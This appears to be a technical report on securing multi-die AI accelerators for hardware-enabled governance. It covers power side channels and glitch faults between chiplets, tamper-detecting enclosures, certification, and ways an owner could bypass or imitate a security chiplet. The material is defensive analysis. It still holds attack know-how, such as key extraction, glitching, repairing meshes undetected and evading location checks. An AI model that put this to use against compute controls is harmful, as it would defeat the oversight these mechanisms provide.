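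Repeating a random 1% of jobs takes much less computation. This would catch at least one of 300 corrupted jobs with about 95% probability, but would catch a single corrupted job with only 1% probability. Different processors also round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow small discrepancies, and a trojan could keep its changes within that allowance.

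## Limiting leakage and faults through the shared power supply

Monitors in an active interposer check messages, but dies also affect each other through their shared power wiring. A compute die that obeys every access rule might still pick up traces of the security chiplet's calculations, or cause errors in them, through this wiring.

### How one die's activity reaches another

Voltage regulators on the board, in the package or on the dies convert the server's supply to the voltage that transistors need, usually below 1 volt. From a board regulator, current flows through copper planes in the board and the substrate, up through solder bumps and the interposer, and into a grid of wires on each die. It returns through a similar ground path. Capacitors along these paths store charge for sudden increases in demand, and the ones nearest the transistors respond fastest. The regulators, conductors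 and capacitors together make up the power delivery network.

Every section of the network has some resistance R and inductance L. If the current through a section rises by ΔI within a time Δt, the voltage beyond it drops by about

ΔV = R·ΔI + L·ΔI/Δt

Capacitors reduce the second term, which depends on how suddenly the current changes. Dies that share a section also share its voltage drop.

Suppose each compute die in the example package draws 400 watts at 0.8 volts, or 500 amperes, while the security chiplet draws 1 watt, or 1.25 amperes. All three share a section of the power supply with a resistance of 50 micro-ohms. When one compute die goes from idle to full load, the voltage at the security chiplet drops by 25 millivolts, about 3%. At full load, the security chiplet lowers the voltage at the compute dies by only 0.06 millivolts. A compute die can therefore disturb the security chiplet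 much more easily than it can eavesdrop on it.

### What a neighbouring die can sense

Logic slows down when its supply voltage drops, so a circuit that times logic also measures voltage. Ring-oscillator sensors do this by counting how many times a signal travels around a loop. In a faster sensor, a clock edge enters a row of gates, and registers record how far it has travelled after a fixed time. In *RDS*, Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović built a sensor from ordinary FPGA wiring, without a ring oscillator or a row of gates, so a tool that searches a design for known sensor circuits could miss it.

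Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer measured this effect between dies in *Reading Between the Dies*. They used five FPGAs, one on their own board and two each from Amazon's and Huawei's clouds. Each FPGA had three dies on a passive silicon interposer. On one die, 4,000 to 6,000 ring oscillators switched on and off to send bits, and 25 ring oscillators on another die received them. The signal remained readable when the third die was between the sender and receiver. With a fifth as many sending oscillators, accuracy fell to a little over 75%.

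The sender in this experiment was designed to transmit, and its oscillators did nothing except load the supply. A security chiplet computing a signature produces a far weaker signal. But the experiment shows that putting circuits on separate dies does not isolate them electrically, so Trojans in two dies could use the shared supply to exchange secret data.

A die can use the shared power supply to detect roughly how busy its neighbour is and when a job starts. Extracting a key is harder, because the power a circuit uses depends only slightly on the bits it processes. An attacker has to record power use during many encryptions and find the key guess that best matches the recordings. This is feasible because the attacker can guess the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to test instead of 2¹²⁸.

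*Spying Across Chiplets* simulated such an attack between two dies that faced each other across a gap of 20 micrometres. A metal plate or line on the second die picked up the electromagnetic field from the first die's power line. The attack recovered the key, but the victim was a tiny circuit that handled a single key byte. The simulation also left out the capacitors that would weaken the signal in a real chip. The simulated spying die had an antenna or something similar, which the example package does not contain.

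Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues extracted a complete AES key on an FPGA in Amazon's cloud (*Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*). Their sensor gave only five different values, but averaging 100 recordings revealed all ten rounds of the encryption. The sensor was right beside the AES circuit, so the result does not show how well the attack would work between dies.

| Position of the sensor | Study | Measurements | Result |
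|---|---|---|---|
| On another die, real hardware | Giechaskiel and colleagues | 10,240 per receiving oscillator in each set-up | Over 99.9% of bits correct at 0.5 to 1.2 megabits per second, or 97.6% at 4.6 megabits per second on the local board |
| On a facing die, simulated | *Spying Across Chiplets* | 256 | One key byte recovered |
| Beside the victim on an FPGA | Glamočanin and colleagues | 500,000 in the first attack, up to 1 million in 30 repetitions | Whole key recovered in 42% of the repeated attempts |

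RSA, a public-key method, can leak much more, because in simple implementations each key bit changes the sequence of operations. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on shared cloud FPGAs, describes a single-device attack that recovered an RSA key from an average of nine encrypted messages.

Separate chips can leak information to each other through a shared power supply. *Remote Inter-chip Power Analysis Side-channel Attacks at Board-level* reports successful attacks from an FPGA on RSA and AES circuits in another chip on the same board. In *Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels*, Giechaskiel and colleagues sent signals between boards that shared only a power supply unit. Dies in one package usually share more of the power delivery network than chips on a board do, so stealing a key across dies is plausible. These results don't show how many measurements it would take.

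Heat also carries information, though slowly. Giechaskiel and colleagues report that earlier heat-based channels on FPGAs carried less than 1 bit per second, which is enough to follow a workload but not a single encryption. Halder and Ray are more concerned about stacked dies, where one layer can track the heat of the next. *On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs* (Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2017) presents a design tool that arranges the circuits in a stack so that temperature reveals less about their activity. The example's security chiplet sits beside the compute dies, so heat is a smaller concern than the shared power supply.

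### Testing for leakage

A designer can test for leakage without carrying out an attack. The tester gives the chip a fixed input or a random one, in random order, and records the supply voltage each time. Welch's t-test then compares the two groups of recordings at each moment:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n the number of recordings. If |t| > 4.5 at any moment, the chip fails, because its power use reveals something about its data. Without any leakage, about seven comparisons in a million would exceed this threshold by chance, so a recording with 10,000 independent moments would have about a 7% chance of a false failure. Testers therefore often repeat the test and count only the moments that fail both times.

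Failing the test doesn't prove that anyone can extract a key. Passing means only that the tester found no leakage with that number of recordings. For two groups of equal size, with N recordings in total, an average difference d and a standard deviation s, t is about (d/s)·√N/2. Reaching 4.5 therefore takes

N ≈ 81·(s/d)²

If the signal is ten times weaker, the tester or attacker needs about a hundred times as many recordings.

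In the example package, suppose 1% of the security chiplet's effect on the supply voltage, or about 0.6 microvolts, depends on the data. If a sensor in a compute die has 1 millivolt of noise, detecting the leak takes about 200 million recordings. Collecting them would take about six hours at 10,000 cryptographic operations per second, but more than six years if the security chiplet used its key only once per second. Limiting how often a key can be used is therefore one of the cheapest defences. The limit must survive restarts, or an attacker could get around it by switching the package off and on.

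### How a disturbance causes errors

At each tick of the clock, registers store the results of the logic before them. If the voltage drops, the logic slows down, and a register may store a value before the correct one arrives. Sudden load changes are the most dangerous. Suppose the compute dies together draw an extra 200 amperes within 10 nanoseconds through a shared section with an inductance of 2 picohenries. Ignoring capacitors, the voltage drops by 10 millivolts because of the section's resistance and another 40 because of its inductance. The total drop is about 6% of the 0.8-volt supply, enough to cause errors in a circuit with little timing margin.

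Such an error can flip a bit or make a processor skip an instruction, such as the comparison that should reject a substituted die. Errors during encryption can reveal the key. Giechaskiel and colleagues cite work in which disturbances made a random number generator less random, and a security chiplet whose nonces became predictable would be open to replay attacks.

*Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes experiments in which one user's high-power circuits caused errors in another user's AES circuit or neural network on the same FPGA. These results may not transfer directly to an accelerator, because an FPGA user can fill the chip with circuits designed to waste power, while accelerator software can only use the arithmetic units already there. But those units draw hundreds of watts, and software controls when they start and stop.

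Other disturbances come from outside the package. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) used voltage glitches to attack the protection of encrypted virtual machines on AMD server processors. It also notes that the regulators in advanced systems typically accept commands to change the voltage. Neither the compute dies nor the server's software should be able to send such commands to the regulator that powers the security chiplet.

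Glitches may affect some parts of a chip more than others. *GlitchSnipe* (Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared et al., 2026) reports that, on several FPGAs, disturbances at different frequencies reached different regions, and moving a circuit slightly could make it much more or less vulnerable. A security chiplet that passes glitch tests on its own might therefore fail in a package with a different power delivery network, so the integrator should repeat the tests after assembly.

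### Giving the security chiplet its own supply

Giechaskiel and colleagues suggest independent power supplies for separate dies, but expect this to reduce performance and increase energy use substantially. For a 1-watt security chiplet, the energy loss is small, since a regulator with 80% efficiency would waste a quarter of a watt. The chiplet would also need its own power bumps, planes and capacitors, which would leave less space for other connections.

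If the owner is the adversary, a dedicated regulator on the board gives them a wire that carries only the security chiplet's current, without noise from the compute dies. A regulator inside the package is harder to reach, and one on the security chiplet can also smooth the current before it leaves the die.

Ghosh, Seo and colleagues compare circuits of this kind in *A Digital Cascoded Signature Attenuation Countermeasure*. Earlier designs, including some based on regulators, withstood attacks with about 10 million measurements. A design that weakens the visible current signal withstood more than 1 billion. At 10,000 operations per second, an attacker would need about 17 minutes to collect 10 million measurements and 28 hours to collect 1 billion. The security chiplet still needs a limit on key use, because someone who keeps the package for years has time to collect either number.

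Regulators in an active interposer could steady the supply for every die. In a design study by Williams and colleagues, this reduced the largest voltage drop by 73.7% compared with a passive interposer. They examined power supply quality, not leakage, but if leakage fell by the same proportion, the signal would be 3.8 times weaker and an attacker would need about 14 times as many measurements.

No arrangement isolates the security chiplet completely. The dies usually still share a ground connection, and their regulators draw from the same supply upstream.

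### Masking secret values

Random masking can protect calculations inside a die as well as signals between dies. The circuit splits a secret value v into two parts, a random value r and v ⊕ r, and calculates with each separately, so an attacker has to combine information about both. With enough noise, each additional part multiplies the number of measurements the attacker needs.

Masking requires extra circuitry and a steady supply of fresh random bits. If it tripled the area of an AES core, the 12-nanometre core described earlier would grow by about 0.12 square millimetres, which is small enough for a security chiplet. Masking all 314 encryption engines on a compute die would add about 37 square millimetres. It makes more sense to mask only the circuits that hold long-term keys and to change the link keys often. Masking does not prevent faults or leakage through the timing of requests on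 the shared network.

### Detecting and surviving glitches

The security chiplet can monitor its own supply with the same kinds of sensors that an attacker would use. According to *ChipletQuake* (2025), such sensors have detected voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks on FPGAs. They should sit close to the circuits they protect, because a glitch may affect only one region. A register's vulnerability to voltage faults also depends partly on its distance from the capacitors and the power grid, according to *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022).

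Ordinary load changes in the compute dies will sometimes set off these sensors. Suppose a sensor checks the voltage 100 million times per second and wrongly raises an alarm once in a trillion checks. Each package would have a false alarm about every three hours, and a fleet of 100,000 packages would have ten per second. A single alarm should therefore make the security chiplet discard the current result and repeat the operation. Erasing its keys would be reasonable only after repeated alarms or an extreme disturbance.

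Monitors can also fail during an attack. *Chypnosis* (2026) describes lowering the voltage enough to stop the clock but not enough to lose the stored data. This attack also prevents the chip from erasing its secrets. The circuit that erases the keys should therefore not depend on the clock or supply it monitors. Voltage sensors defeat the basic version of the attack.

Redundant checks help when a glitch gets past the monitors. The security chiplet can compare a die's response twice, with a random delay in between, and accept the die only if both comparisons succeed. If a glitch has a 1% chance of defeating each comparison independently, it has a 0.01% chance of defeating both. The second comparison adds little time, but *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) describes using several glitches in one attack to overcome protections on Arm-based microcontrollers. The second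 comparison should therefore use a different circuit or method, so that repeating the same glitch doesn't defeat it.

Compute dies can also increase their load more gradually. Spreading the 200-ampere increase over 1 microsecond instead of 10 nanoseconds reduces the inductive part of the voltage drop from 40 millivolts to 0.4. If the load jumped 10,000 times per second, the delays would take up at most 1% of the running time. A limiter built into the compute dies would slow load increases caused by malicious software, but a trojan in the same die could bypass it. The security chiplet has to rely on its own regulator and monitors for protection against the trojan.

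The security chiplet can most safely check the other dies before they start heavy work, when they cannot cause large voltage drops. However, the compute dies also produce little noise then, so an owner with laboratory equipment gets the clearest recordings. For the example package, checking before heavy work is still the better choice, as long as the security chiplet masks its long-term keys and limits how often it uses them.

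## Detecting that a package has been opened

Most laboratory attacks by a chip's owner start with removing the package lid. Laser probing, touching a wire with a needle and swapping a memory stack all require this, although a voltage glitch can be delivered through the server's power supply without opening the package. An enclosure that shows whether it has been opened therefore gives some protection even when the links inside are unencrypted.

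### Leaving a trace or erasing the keys

A tamper-evident enclosure has a part, such as a seal or a brittle coating, that is hard to open and restore without leaving a trace. The enclosure needs no battery. But the package keeps working after an attack, and its keys stay valid until somebody finds the trace. Finding it requires a record of how the seal or coating looked when new, and inspectors with physical access to the machine, which its owner must allow.

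A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion and a circuit that reacts, usually by erasing keys. It doesn't depend on inspectors, but the sensors generally need a battery while the machine is unplugged, including during shipping. The keys also have to be in memory that the circuit can erase before the attacker reaches it.

Whether seals are enough depends on how much the owner fears discovery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who will pay for expensive attacks but want to stay undetected, from open ones, who don't care if they are discovered. Seals can deter a covert adversary, but an open one will break them, so the enclosure would have to disable the hardware if someone opens it.

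Inspectors can check a random sample of packages if the owner would have to tamper with many of them. Suppose the owner has opened 1% of 100,000 packages, and a seal check detects an opened package half the time. Checking a random sample of 598 packages then has a 95% chance of detecting at least one that was opened. But an owner who wants to copy a model's weights may need to open only one package, and a sample of the same size would have about a 0.3% chance of detecting it.

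### Conductive meshes

Banks and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers built to resist physical attack. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe how IBM protected one of these modules:

1. The factory wraps the module in a flexible plastic sheet with four layers of printed conductive tracks, and encases it in opaque resin.
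2. A battery-powered circuit inside continuously measures the resistance of the tracks.
3. A drill or blade that goes through the sheet breaks a track, which changes the resistance.
4. The circuit erases the keys, which exist only in battery-powered memory.

The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. If the tracks are w wide and another layer covers the gaps between them, any hole 2w across cuts a track. If some gaps are visible and as wide as the tracks, the hole has to be 3w across to guarantee a cut. IBM's tracks are at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer, while a competing HP module used tracks 1 millimetre wide.

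The battery causes most of the practical problems. If it runs flat, the keys are lost. The IBM module works only between 10 and 35 °C, and such modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs because heat or cold in transit could set off the alarm. A track's resistance is also fairly easy to imitate. If an attacker can work on a mesh while nothing is monitoring it, they can measure a track and replace it with a matching resistor.

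### Covers that produce the key

A cover does not need the battery if its own electrical variation serves as a PUF, because damage to the cover then changes the key. *B-TREPID* (2018) presented such an envelope. Immler and colleagues followed it with a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board, 14 centimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick.

The cover has 16 conductors in one layer and 16 in another, which cross to form 256 small capacitors. Variations in the etching give each capacitor a slightly different capacitance. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the differences between 128 pairs of capacitors, derives a key from them and uses it to encrypt the device's sensitive data. At each later start-up, the circuit checks for broken or joined conductors, measures the capacitors again and rebuilds the key with error correction. Once the device is running,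 the circuit keeps measuring and erases the decrypted data if it detects a change.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several. A hole 0.3 millimetres across changed at least 23 of the 128 values, which destroyed about 80 bits of the key's unpredictability. When they drilled a hole of the same size and reconnected the broken tracks, only eight values were wrong. That leaves about 28 bits, which a computer can easily guess if the attacker can also read the other values. A separate check of each capacitor's absolute value still exposed the repair, so an attacker would have to disable that check too.

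Making a cover tolerate temperature changes also makes it less sensitive to damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this as the central dilemma of such enclosures, because error correction that compensates for temperature also masks small holes. In tests on three covers between −20 and 60 °C, widening the ranges of measurements that count as the same value was enough to absorb the drift. The remaining margin for noise is 3.29 standard deviations on each side, so a value would leave its range about once in 1,000 readings, which error correction can repair. But an attacker would choose to drill at the enrolment temperature, where there is no drift to use up the margin and all of it can hide damage.

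### Impedance and radio waves

The power wiring can also show that something has changed. An instrument sends a small signal into it and measures how much comes back. If the wiring has impedance Z at that frequency and the instrument has impedance Z₀, the reflected fraction is

Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

Measuring impedance at many frequencies shows roughly where a change is. *ChipletQuake* explains that the result depends mostly on the regulator and the circuit board at low frequencies, and on the interposer and the dies at very high ones. The sensor in *ChipletQuake* is a digital circuit on one of the dies, so the package can check itself without an external instrument. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) cites earlier work that used impedance to find tampering on circuit boards, and argues that impedance should also reveal changes to a die.

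Comparing impedance detects a swapped die or an altered interposer better than a missing lid. The lid isn't part of the power wiring, so removing it may barely change the impedance. The dies' impedance probably also shifts with temperature and load, so the comparison should take place in a fixed state, such as early in start-up.

Radio waves can cover a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case. One sends signals at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and the other measures how strongly each arrives after bouncing around the case. If a is the strength now and b the strength in the reference measurement, the deviation at one frequency is

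d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

A monitor averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high. Fans and temperature changes also affect the signal, so the researchers first recorded 300 normal measurements and dropped the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues later added a panel of 64 switchable reflectors. Changing the reflectors at random makes the correct pattern unpredictable, so an attacker who has studied an identical machine can't transmit a fake pattern.

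| Test | Smallest disturbance detected | Samples and conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitive cover | 0.3 mm hole | 115 covers measured, three of them from −20 to 60 °C | About 1 in 1,000 readings per value by design, before error correction |
| Radio, empty box | 0.1 mm needle, 16 mm deep | One box, no fans or heat | Not a test of daily use |
| Radio, running server | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep | One server, 117 positions, ten days of changing load | Normal and tampered readings overlapped slightly at times |
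| Radio, desktop computer | 0.3 mm needle, 20 mm deep | One computer, 250 positions | None, because of how the threshold was set |

The last result looks better than it is. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold at the largest deviation they measured without a needle. If that was the highest of about 250 similar readings, the next normal reading has roughly a 1 in 250 chance of exceeding it. At that rate, a monitor taking one reading per second would raise a false alarm about every four minutes. Detection also depended on a wide band of frequencies. With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth the method missed no needles, but with 20 megahertz and a fixed reflector setting it missed 77.2%.

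Radio sensing is unlikely to work inside a package. Staat and colleagues note that it is insensitive within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall. At 9 gigahertz, that distance is about 8 millimetres, more than the height of a typical package. Their method also needs a battery, because the monitor has to treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, presents a way to use radio waves to protect a secret without a circuit that detects attacks or deletes data.

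### Passive fingerprints

An inspector can also compare the package with a record of features that are hard to reproduce. The integrator photographs or scans the finished package, signs the record, and stores it away from the owner. Later, the inspector takes a new image under the same conditions, aligns it with the original using fixed marks, and measures how well the two match.

Photographs work well for checking random surface patterns. If the integrator mixes coloured particles into the resin around the lid, an intruder who cuts the resin has to put thousands of particles back in place to hide the cut. Immler and colleagues, whose own enclosure uses such a mix, expect inspectors to notice when it has been disturbed. But a photograph covers only the surface, so it would miss an entry from below if the resin doesn't extend there.

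X-rays can show drilling as well as the solder joints. An X-ray image of one of the capacitive covers revealed a 0.2-millimetre hole through a solid copper layer. Neither flat nor three-dimensional images revealed the capacitances, so this inspection would not help anyone copy the key. Acoustic imaging could record the bubbles in the material under the lid, which would form a new pattern if someone removed the lid and glued it back. Acoustic imaging usually requires putting the part in water, so the package would have to come out of the server.

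Years of heating and cooling may enlarge the bubbles and crack the solder. The integrator could measure these changes by ageing some packages and scanning them again. Without such data, an inspector can't tell an old package from a carefully reopened one.

Like a record of wire delays, a fingerprint can't reveal changes made before the integrator recorded it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration as well.

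### What certification tests

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as seals. From level 3 up, a module has to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. At level 3, a switch under a removable cover can be enough, as in the module that protects keys in Amazon's cloud. Level 4 requires protection on all sides and against extreme temperatures and voltages.

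A module's FIPS 140 security level doesn't indicate how small a hole it can detect. HP's coarse mesh passed at both level 3 and level 4 of the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Immler and colleagues found that the only apparent difference was that the level 4 module also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. The rules for payment hardware are more specific and require tracks and gaps about 0.15 millimetres wide, which corresponds to a 0.3-millimetre drill.

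Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, lets a manufacturer state what a product should resist. Evaluators then score the effort a successful attack takes, and the product passes if the score is high enough. Drilling a hole doesn't count as an attack unless it leads to something valuable. Scoring effort suits enclosures well because every enclosure can be opened with enough effort.

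Neither scheme was designed for AI accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests extending FIPS levels 3 and 4 with requirements for side channels and high-performance hardware. It also notes that much of the research is on smart cards and microcontrollers, which use far less power than AI accelerators.

### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

Heat is the most obvious problem. A layer of thickness d, area A and thermal conductivity k that carries a heat flow P has a temperature difference across it of

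ΔT = P·d / (k·A)

The plastic and adhesive in the capacitive cover are 0.129 millimetres thick in total. If they conduct 0.2 watts per metre per degree, which is typical of plastics, and 1 kilowatt flows evenly through a lid of 50 square centimetres, the lid would be 129 °C hotter than the cooler above it, and no accelerator could run that way. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride conducts heat several hundred times better and would bring the difference below 1 °C, but it is brittle, and using it would mean redesigning the mesh.

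The underside is also hard to protect, because thousands of power and data contacts pass through it and a mesh can't cover them. The enclosure should therefore include the circuit board and its voltage regulators. The example package's two compute dies need 1,000 amperes at 0.8 volts, but power could then enter the enclosure at 48 volts, which takes about 17 amperes for the same load and needs far smaller openings. Data cables still have to leave the enclosure, and an attacker may be able to reach in beside them.

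Temperature swings wear out the enclosure. Tests of the capacitive cover stopped at 60 °C, but the FPGA in the laser experiment got hotter than that while idle without its heatsink. Immler and colleagues also aged covers at 90 °C in humid air, and most values returned to normal, except in flaps that they had not glued down. They suggest enrolling the cover again if it ages. But an owner who can do this alone could open the package, alter it and enrol the damaged cover, so someone other than the owner must approve a new enrolment.

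Repairs also give an attacker a legitimate explanation for a broken seal. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If hardware caused about 360 interruptions in total, the rate was roughly 0.15 per accelerator per year, or 11 per year for a rack of 72. If one in five required opening the enclosure, technicians would open a sealed rack about twice a year.

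If a false alarm erases a package's key, the package has to go to a trusted party for a new one or be scrapped. With one false alarm per enclosure every 100 years, a fleet of 100,000 separately enclosed packages would have 1,000 a year, and a training run on 16,000 of them would lose a package about every two days. That is rare compared with the nearly nine interruptions a day in Meta's run, but restarting doesn't restore an erased key. As with the glitch sensors, a single weak alarm should therefore not erase permanent keys, but waiting for alarms from several sensors must not give an attacker time to disable the circuit.

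### FlexHEG's secure enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposed way for AI developers to prove how they use their accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (James Petrie and Onni Aarne, April 2025) describes a guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's work and a secure enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator permanently when somebody breaks in.

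They don't settle on one size of enclosure:

| Boundary | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Small area to attack, protection early in the supply chain | Needs the chip designer's help and a mesh that conducts heat |
| Accelerator board or server tray | Can include the cooler and fit standard dimensions | Cables, coolant or air must pass through |
| Rack | Faster to design and deploy | One break-in exposes many accelerators, and repairs are frequent |

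A small enclosure inside a larger one would combine some of these advantages, since the outer one makes it harder to bring tools near the chip. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Spare accelerators in a sealed rack could take over from failed ones, so nobody has to open the rack.

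To disable an accelerator, the enclosure could discharge a capacitor into the chip, permanently change thousands of one-time memory bits, or ignite a thin layer of reactive metal powder. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, while the memory bits would have to be designed into the chip. A PUF cover could instead protect firmware that the accelerator needs. This protection is weaker against a state, because one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every device. Rebuilding a PUF key may also take seconds, so the cover needs faster sensors while the device is running.

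Their first proposed project, a more modest one, would add tamper-evident protection to existing data centres within one to three years, using seals, locks and cameras adapted from nuclear inspections. They estimate that it would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and they want outside teams to try to defeat the protection.

States can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is unknown. Spending $1 million to open an accelerator is worthwhile if the attacker can steal model weights from it, but not if the attacker has to do the same to each of 100,000 accelerators to unlock them. It is also unclear how far operators can reduce maintenance. Finally, a state that helps design the enclosure could build in a weakness that only it knows about.

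### What an inspector or remote verifier can conclude

| Option | Inspector on site | Remote verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Seal or passive fingerprint | The recorded surface or layers show no detectable change | Nothing, without a recent inspection |
| Battery-backed mesh that erases keys | The mesh is intact and the circuit has reported no alarm | A fresh signature means the key survived, so the sensors have probably detected no break-in |
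| PUF cover | The cover still produces the enrolled key | A fresh signature means the cover was close enough to its original state at the last start-up |
| Impedance sensing | The power wiring matches the record, if the inspector uses a separate instrument | The measuring die reports a match, and the verifier has to trust that die |
| Radio sensing | The inside of the case matches the reference | The monitor reports no large change, and the verifier has to trust the monitor and its power supply |

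Conclusions drawn from signatures no longer hold if an attacker has copied the key without triggering the sensors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, and doesn't rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys alone.

A remote verifier also has to find out why an accelerator has stopped responding. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any that stop. But accelerators that break stop sending the signal too. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators fail permanently each year, an owner could hide 50 opened ones among the 1,000 failures by reporting them as broken or lost. The signal is therefore useful only if the owner has to hand over failed accelerators for inspection and account for missing ones.

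## Binding an AI accelerator's compute dies to its security chiplet

A fresh signature from the security chiplet proves that the chiplet works and still holds its key, but not that the compute dies beside it are doing the declared work or would stop if the chiplet stopped authorizing them. Enforcing a rule through AI hardware therefore requires a connection between the chiplet and the compute dies that the hardware's owner can't break.

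### What hardware-enabled mechanisms do

Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms involve operating licences, location checks, usage metering or workload verification.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that blocks an accelerator unless it has current firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. The licence is a signed permission that expires, so a regulator could stop a smuggled accelerator without finding it, by not renewing its licence.

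A location check measures how quickly an accelerator answers a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an accelerator that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar considers such checks feasible within about a year because they can use the attestation that chips already have. The checks detect violations but don't prevent them, and they reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored.

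Usage metering counts operations, for instance to show that a training run stayed below a limit. NVIDIA's H100 already has suitable counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Firmware can access them, and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

Workload verification checks what the accelerator computed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which the hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. The developer later gives an auditor the matching snapshots, with the code and data that led from each one to the next.

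### The assumption of a single chip

CNAS describes mechanisms "built directly into chips or associated hardware", and IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* places them in "the hardware of AI chips themselves". If a chip is a single die, the owner can't remove the security circuit and keep the compute circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that a foundry prints both from the same masks, so nobody can divert dies before the security circuit is added.

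These protections disappear when the security chiplet is separate. A location check, for example, shows where the signing key is. If the compute dies can run without the security chiplet, the owner could leave the chiplets in an approved data centre, with power and a network connection, where they would return genuine answers on time while the compute dies were used in another country.

### Where current accelerators keep their root of trust

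NVIDIA's H100, which has one compute die, is the best documented AI accelerator. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it starts up from NVIDIA's drivers, patents and public statements. The security processors that protect its fused identity key are on the main die. As in DICE, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports.

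Some H100 boards have a second root of trust outside the package. This chip controls the board's flash memory and checks the first firmware before the GPU's own ROM checks it again, according to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The answer there lists the chip as "if present", which implies that the GPU can start without it.

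Makers disclose less about packages with several compute dies. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Blackwell GPUs use the same type of on-chip root of trust as the H100. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* places the fused signing key in "the GPU" but doesn't specify which die has it or how that die checks the other. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) shows a Google accelerator that closely resembles the example package, and AMD describes its MI455X in similar terms.

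| Accelerator | Main dies | Disclosed root of trust | Die named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | One compute die and memory stacks | Security processors on the main die, sometimes also a chip on the board | Yes |
| NVIDIA B300 | Two compute dies and memory stacks | Signing key fused into the GPU | No |
| Google Ironwood | Two compute dies and eight memory stacks | Controller among the host and management functions | No |
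| AMD MI455X | Eight compute dies, two fabric and cache dies, 12 memory stacks | Silicon root of trust on the GPU, with SPDM support | No |

None of these companies describes a separate security chiplet inside the package. Their roots of trust may all be on compute or input/output dies. A buyer can't tell from the public documents whether every compute die depends on a root of trust.

A similar gap exists between packages. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a cloud customer using several B300 GPUs can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but can't include the routing tables of the switches between them in the attestation evidence.

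### Six ways to separate the check from the computation

An owner who wants to avoid the rules could try any of the following:

- Remove the security chiplet or cut its connections.
- Exchange it for a genuine one from another package, perhaps one with a clean usage record.
- Imitate it with a device that gives the expected answers.
- Replace its firmware with a version that doesn't enforce the rules.
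- Move a compute die to another package.
- Leave the chiplet intact and ignore it, if the compute dies don't need it to work.

Moving a compute die is probably the hardest attack, because the die has far more contacts than the memory stacks that smugglers already strip from packages. If the design lets an attacker bypass the security chiplet, doing so requires no laboratory.

The start-up sequence described earlier doesn't prevent these attacks on its own. In that sequence, the security chiplet checks the compute dies and then lets them open their links. Binding also requires the compute dies to check the security chiplet, and their own hardware to keep them switched off until that check succeeds.

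### Pairing keys at assembly

The integrator can pair the dies of the example package after the final test:

1. The security chiplet and each compute die check each other's certificates.
2. Each compute die burns a hash of the security chiplet's public key into 256 one-time fuses.
3. At every start-up, the compute die sends a nonce, which the security chiplet signs.
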